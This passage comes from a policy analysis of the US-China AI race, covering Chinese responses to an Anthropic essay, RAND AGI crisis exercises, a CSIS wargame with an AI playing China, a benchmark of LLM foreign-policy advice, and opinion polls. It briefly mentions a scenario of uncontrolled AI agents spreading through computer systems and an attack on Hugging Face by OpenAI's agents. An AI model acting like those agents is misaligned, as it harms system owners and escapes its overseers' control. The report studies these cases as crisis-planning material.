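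Liu's first reason applies the logic of the prisoner's dilemma to his own career. His second is closer to the fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks AI could lead either to plenty for all or to a world in which a few companies keep the best systems for themselves. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share, and he compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but suggests that Liu probably considered it a fair answer to Amodei's attacks on the Chinese system.

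Liu speaks for himself, and DeepSeek has neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it. But online comments were overwhelmingly supportive, and state-owned media covered the post sympathetically. For Liu, the prospect of a permanent American lead is a reason to work harder. Walt's theory predicts this response when the stronger side looks hostile, and Amodei's essay, with its talk of grave danger, made Chinese engineers see Anthropic as more hostile.

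Zhang adds that Chinese political analysts tend to explain American executives' behavior by their companies' finances and to look for a coordinated plan against China. They often miss how sincerely some Americans believe what they say about AI and democracy. An analyst who makes this mistake will treat a real warning about safety as a trick.

### The Chinese reply and American answers

Beijing officially replied on 14 September, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

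China Daily, another state newspaper, made the fullest case. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the newspaper's claim that the American companies were making a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win friendly policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. China Daily compared their plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". It also accepted that AI carries risks, and said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

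China Daily's first charge is largely correct, since Amodei openly asks for chip controls to keep China behind. The other two concern motives, which nobody outside the companies can check. Lizzi Lee raised a practical difficulty in comments to the Associated Press. If Washington wants China's help with safety while denying it computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

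In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. China Daily instead describes Anthropic's essay as a plan to contain China. Each has a different part of the plan in mind, since slower American progress would help China but tighter chip controls would hurt it.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) accepts Beijing's main objection, that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore argues that Washington should threaten to throttle China's AI through trade to obtain a mutual slowdown. Salib would use chip controls to get a deal that binds both sides, whereas Anthropic's paper supports them as a way to preserve the US lead. Salib's approach would work only if Beijing believed that Washington would ease the pressure once China agreed, and American officials who want the largest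 possible lead give it little reason to believe that.

### Whether any company has deferred

No leading developer has publicly accepted a rival's superiority and stopped. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is mutual restraint, because both companies accept the same inspection.

Some weaker companies have stopped competing to build the most advanced models. In early 2025 the Chinese start-up 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training the largest models and began building products on DeepSeek's models. This is close to deference, because 01.AI gave up when richer competitors proved too strong. Apple's January 2026 agreement to base its AI on Google's Gemini is a weaker example, since Apple was buying a component and kept its own research. DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens are not examples of deference because they never tried to build frontier models.

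These examples fit the earlier model in which losing does limited harm to a trailing state. 01.AI's owners could put their money into another business, and DeepSeek had no power to disarm or tax them. They did not have to rely on DeepSeek's goodwill, because they could keep a copy of its AI model. Beijing would be in a very different position if it believed that an American lead threatened its rule, because a government cannot move into another business and would have to live with whatever the stronger side did next.

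## What crisis exercises, simulations and surveys show

No government has yet had to respond to a rival's AGI, but researchers can put experienced people in a simulated crisis and record what they recommend. A president in a real crisis would probably hear many of the same arguments from advisers.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND runs a series of two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI". Most published runs simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe how a session works:

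1. RAND selects ten to 16 people for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. They play members of the committee, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.
2. In the first turn, they receive intelligence reports and public information about a crisis. An expert briefs them and takes questions.
3. They discuss what the crisis means for the United States, consider options from their fictional staffs and recommend a course to the president.
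4. In the second turn, new information changes the crisis and they advise the president again.

Players represent the interests of their office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. They need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. Notetakers record each discussion, and the researchers compare the runs.

When the first report on the series came out, Girven, who works on it at RAND, wrote that the team had held 52 sessions on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each session had about 13 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

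Girven says the sessions are for preparedness rather than prediction. RAND wants to learn which questions players struggle with, which capabilities they wish the government had, and which plans officials should write in advance. The sessions can still show how beliefs about AI affect advice, but RAND did not design them to measure whether officials would defer to a stronger rival.

### Two Moonshots

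*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the most relevant scenario, which is about a race with China. If the sessions were the usual size, between 60 and 96 people took part in total.

In the first turn, players read American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. That is about 16 times China's private investment in AI in 2025. In the second turn, they learn that a leading American AI company has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and wants direct government support.

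Players had to decide whether to believe either claim. China might not be able to reach AGI in a year however much it spent, and a company that wants government help has a reason to exaggerate. Players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some saw an opportunity to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

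Their advice about China depended on what they believed about AGI.

| What a player believed | What the player tended to recommend |
|---|---|
| The first country to build AGI gains a first-mover advantage | A more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures |
| Falling behind China is a greater danger than AI itself | Countering China's progress or speeding up America's |
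| AI itself is a serious danger to humanity | Giving up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China |

Belief in a first-mover advantage also affected how seriously players considered steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China harder to control. Players disagreed about how much time the government had to act, partly because they defined AGI differently. Someone who thinks of AGI as a very good office assistant will see less urgency than someone who expects it to design weapons. Players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

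The exercises are some evidence that experienced people weigh both the prize for coming first and the shared danger, the two things that matter most in Abraham and colleagues' model.

But RAND observed the players' beliefs rather than assigning them, so a player who already favoured confronting China may have used the first-mover argument to justify it. An experiment could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of the groups that the advantage would last for decades, and the other half that China could copy the technology within months. If the first half gave more aggressive advice, the belief would be the likely cause.

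The players who wanted an understanding with China feared the technology rather than China's strength, so they were not deferring. RAND's key takeaways from the six runs include no recommendation to yield.

Two Moonshots is a weak test of deference because the players never face a superior rival. In the first turn China has a plan and a budget but no AGI, and in the second an American company claims to have reached AGI. RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, where China holds the advantage, puts players closer to the position of a trailing state.

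Chinese officials' advice may depend on the same beliefs, but that is an inference from Americans to people with different information, careers and fears.

### Crises with an unclear cause

Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times, begins with a massive cyberattack on the United States that the government struggles to trace. About a week later in the game, players learn that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents, whose goals are unknown and which are spreading through the world's computer systems.

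Before they knew the cause, players variously blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and their recommended responses differed so much that some were incompatible. A retaliatory strike on China, for example, would make it much harder to ask Beijing for help in shutting down rogue AI agents. Players therefore wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also wanted infrastructure that could survive an attack and a plan for finding and shutting down infected systems. They said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write such a plan.

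The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes this scenario less far-fetched than it was in 2025. If a weaker government mistook an unintended attack of this kind for a rival's show of strength, it might even make concessions.

RAND held ten more exercises on a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report that the 119 participants included senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. Participants' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or only made existing threats worse. They also had to judge whether it was better to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

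In all three scenarios, the players based their advice on judgements they could not check during the crisis. This is partly because of how the series was designed. One of RAND's research questions is which issues the players were trying to make sense of, so its reports were likely to emphasise uncertain judgements. The result from Two Moonshots is more informative because it connects particular beliefs with particular advice.

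European governments have the added problem of depending on foreign companies for information as well as technology. In Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, governments in the simulated crisis relied on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help. The researchers suggest that governments could use public funding and purchasing to get more information. Canada has prepared for similar problems. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. Participants came from government, universities and business.

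### Who plays Beijing

In RAND's exercises, players respond to events that RAND has scripted in advance. The script includes China's actions, so the exercises provide no evidence of how Beijing would react to American advice.

*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise about a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. On 21 July 2026, CSIS invited members of two House committees to play the American side. An AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played China. CSIS had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

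Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI software that schedules cargo. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The legislators spread their defences widely. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and delayed them by three to five days, then turned to the logistics software that the Americans had left exposed.

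Sitting legislators are closer to power than most people who take part in such games, but they could only place tokens, so they could not propose a truce or make a concession over Taiwan. CSIS goes too far in concluding that the game showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, because no Chinese decision-maker played the same turns for comparison. CSIS also trained the agent partly on its own studies of cyber strategy, so the agent may have reproduced an American view of China. An agent trained on past hacking operations will tend to hack, and it can't show whether Xi would instead negotiate, wait or give way.

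Artificial stakes are a problem in all these exercises. Players who recommend risking war have no army to lose and no voters to answer to. Some may be bolder than they would be in office, while others may be more cautious because colleagues are watching. People who agree to join an AGI exercise may also take AGI more seriously than the average official.

RAND's donors may share that concern. Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who help fund its AGI centre's research, have both long supported work on the dangers of AI. RAND says its donors do not influence its findings.

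### Asking language models to choose

Benjamin Jensen, who co-created Red Kraken, had earlier tested how ordinary language models approach foreign policy. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios, 100 of them about alliances. They produced 66,473 questions by swapping different countries into each scenario.

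Every alliance question asked the model to choose between balancing and one of three alternatives, which were bandwagoning, buck-passing (leaving other states to do the balancing) and power maximisation (seeking dominance for oneself). In one scenario, a rising state builds up its armed forces and creates new regional institutions to challenge the world's dominant power. A nearby state must decide whether to balance against the rising state or join it in the hope of a more advantageous world order. The researchers used pairs of countries such as China and Japan, or the United States and Canada.

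Balancing was every model's most common recommendation for each of the five countries the researchers studied most closely: the United States, China, Britain, India and Russia. Bandwagoning often came second or third. For Russia, it came second for three of the seven models.

The design partly produces this ranking, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, because balancing was an option in every question while each alternative appeared in only some. If the alternatives appeared equally often, a model answering at random would choose balancing half the time and each alternative only a sixth of the time.

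The models are also old. The researchers tested the closed ones in December 2024, and newer models might answer differently.

Even a perfectly designed test of a language model would be poor evidence about a head of government. The model learns from text, probably including the work of scholars who expect states to balance, and may repeat their theory. It has no country to defend, no rivals at home and no secret intelligence. It also answers the question the researcher wrote, whereas a leader can delay, bargain or redefine the problem. The sample scenario does not test deference either, because the state that bandwagons in it does so for gain, as in Schweller's theory.

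The results also depended on the model and on the country it was advising. In scenarios where the choice was whether to use force, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. None recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. An analyst who used such a model to predict Beijing's behaviour might therefore expect more restraint than the evidence supports.

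Jensen and colleagues, however, wanted to warn governments about hidden biases in models that officials might consult, rather than to predict what leaders would do. If a leader's staff used one of these models to draft options in a crisis, the model's preferences could affect the decision, even though we can learn little from them about the leader's own.

### Who Americans think is ahead

American politicians generally agree that the United States is ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about how far. In a July report on a war game, Defense One (2026) quoted Representative Michael McCaul, who was describing his committee's briefings on AI, as saying that China was "three to five months behind us". He added that this was not very long. Trump has put the lead at "a year".

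Far fewer ordinary Americans believe that their country is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults that Pew conducted from 22 to 28 June. Pew asked whether, overall, the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, China was more advanced, or the two were about equal (*Topline questionnaire*, 2026). Respondents could also say that they were not sure. Pew varied which country came first, so the order should not have favoured either.

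| Percentage who say | US more advanced | About equal | China more advanced | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 12 | 18 | 36 | 33 |
| Republicans and those who lean that way | 17 | 20 | 30 | 33 |
| Democrats and those who lean that way | 9 | 16 | 43 | 32 |
| Men | 18 | 22 | 31 | 29 |
| Women | 7 | 14 | 41 | 37 |
| People who use AI chatbots | 16 | 20 | 36 | 28 |
| People who do not | 9 | 16 | 36 | 38 |

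Trump has not convinced even his own party's supporters that the United States leads in AI. They are almost twice as likely to say China is ahead as to say the United States is. Seth (2026) reports in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* that Trump again said America was leading on the day Pew published the results. The survey ended before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so that model can't have influenced the answers.

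Pew's question was broad, which may explain some of the difference between public opinion and the test results. It did not specify model quality, so a respondent could reasonably have been thinking of robots, factories or cheap apps. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to put the United States ahead, but no less likely to put China ahead.

Although many Americans think China is already ahead, only 43% told Pew that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 34% called it somewhat important and 22% not too or not at all important. People aged 65 and over were much more likely than those under 30 to call it extremely or very important (56% against 26%), and Republicans were more likely to do so than Democrats (54% against 34%). A Republican president therefore has more reason than a Democratic one to worry about seeming to lose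 the race.

Many voters would also accept some risk of losing the lead. In a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April, described in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), a majority preferred stricter AI regulation even when the question described it as something that might give up the American lead to China. This is nearly the opposite of Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled away.

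These voters chose safety over a lead, which is different from accepting Chinese demands. Most of them have probably never thought about a decisive strategic advantage, and they might answer differently if a pollster explained the idea. Still, the result suggests that an American president could agree to mutual limits on AI without losing most voters, if he could defend the limits as a safety measure.

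### Opinion in allied countries

People in several countries allied with the United States also think China is ahead. The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and published the results in June 2026. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*, respondents in 11 of the countries put China ahead in AI capability and innovation. At least 40% of respondents in Canada, Britain and France held this view. In Germany, only 23% thought the United States was ahead.

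In Public First's survey, 24% of Americans put China ahead, compared with 36% in Pew's survey the same month. Public First asked about capability and innovation, while Pew asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. If wording alone caused the 12-point difference, neither figure precisely measures what Americans believe.

An earlier poll by Public First for Politico had similar results. *Poll* (2026), a blog's reprint of Politico's article from March, reports that people in Canada, Germany, France and Britain increasingly saw China as more dependable than the United States. They also believed China led in advanced technologies, including AI. The Europeans thought they could reduce their reliance on the United States more easily than their reliance on China. The same company conducted both polls, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between polls by different companies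 would be.

Survey respondents do not necessarily trust the country they consider ahead in AI. The South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026) reports that respondents' trust in Chinese AI was lower than their belief in its capability. In a free market, this distrust could limit China's ability to turn a perceived lead into influence, though companies that download open-weight models may worry less about who made them.

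General attitudes to the two countries have also moved in China's favour. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 36 countries and territories. More people had favourable views of China than of the United States in 25 places, while the United States did better in only six (Michigan Public, 2026). More people also viewed Xi favourably than Trump in 22 places, though many had little confidence in either. Pew conducted the survey from February to May, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, so the results may partly reflect anger about the war.

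These attitudes were not about AI, but Walt's theory suggests they could affect how a government responds to another country's lead in AI. A government whose citizens find China less threatening can buy Chinese AI models with less opposition at home.

So far, public opinion has not determined which side governments choose. Britain was one of the first partners in Pax Silica, although at least 40% of Britons think China is ahead in AI. Ministers depend on American intelligence and military support, which few voters consider when they answer a poll about AI. Ministers may also have seen test results that the public has not.

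Public First did not poll in China, so its results can't show whether Chinese citizens think their own country is ahead. Even if they do, Xi could act against public opinion more easily than Trump could, because Xi does not face competitive elections.

### Surveys of experts

Surveys of AI experts may be no better a guide to leaders' views than surveys of the public, because AI experts don't necessarily have experience of government. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, surveyed 120 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and 400 registered American voters. More than half of each group wanted international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental groups to manage the risks of advanced AI. The voters were more worried than the experts and more willing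 to slow development.

Only 1.5% of the 8,000 experts contacted took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI's risks. Their support for treaties shows that some of the people who build AI favour international control, but it is not evidence of what a defence minister would recommend if a rival were about to reach AGI.

Jensen and colleagues suggest giving their scenarios to international relations scholars or foreign policy professionals and comparing the responses with the models' answers. A version for serving officials could describe a rival's AI lead, randomly vary the lead's size and expected duration, and include deference as a choice. The officials would know it was only a survey, but their answers would be more relevant than those of voters, engineers or chatbots.
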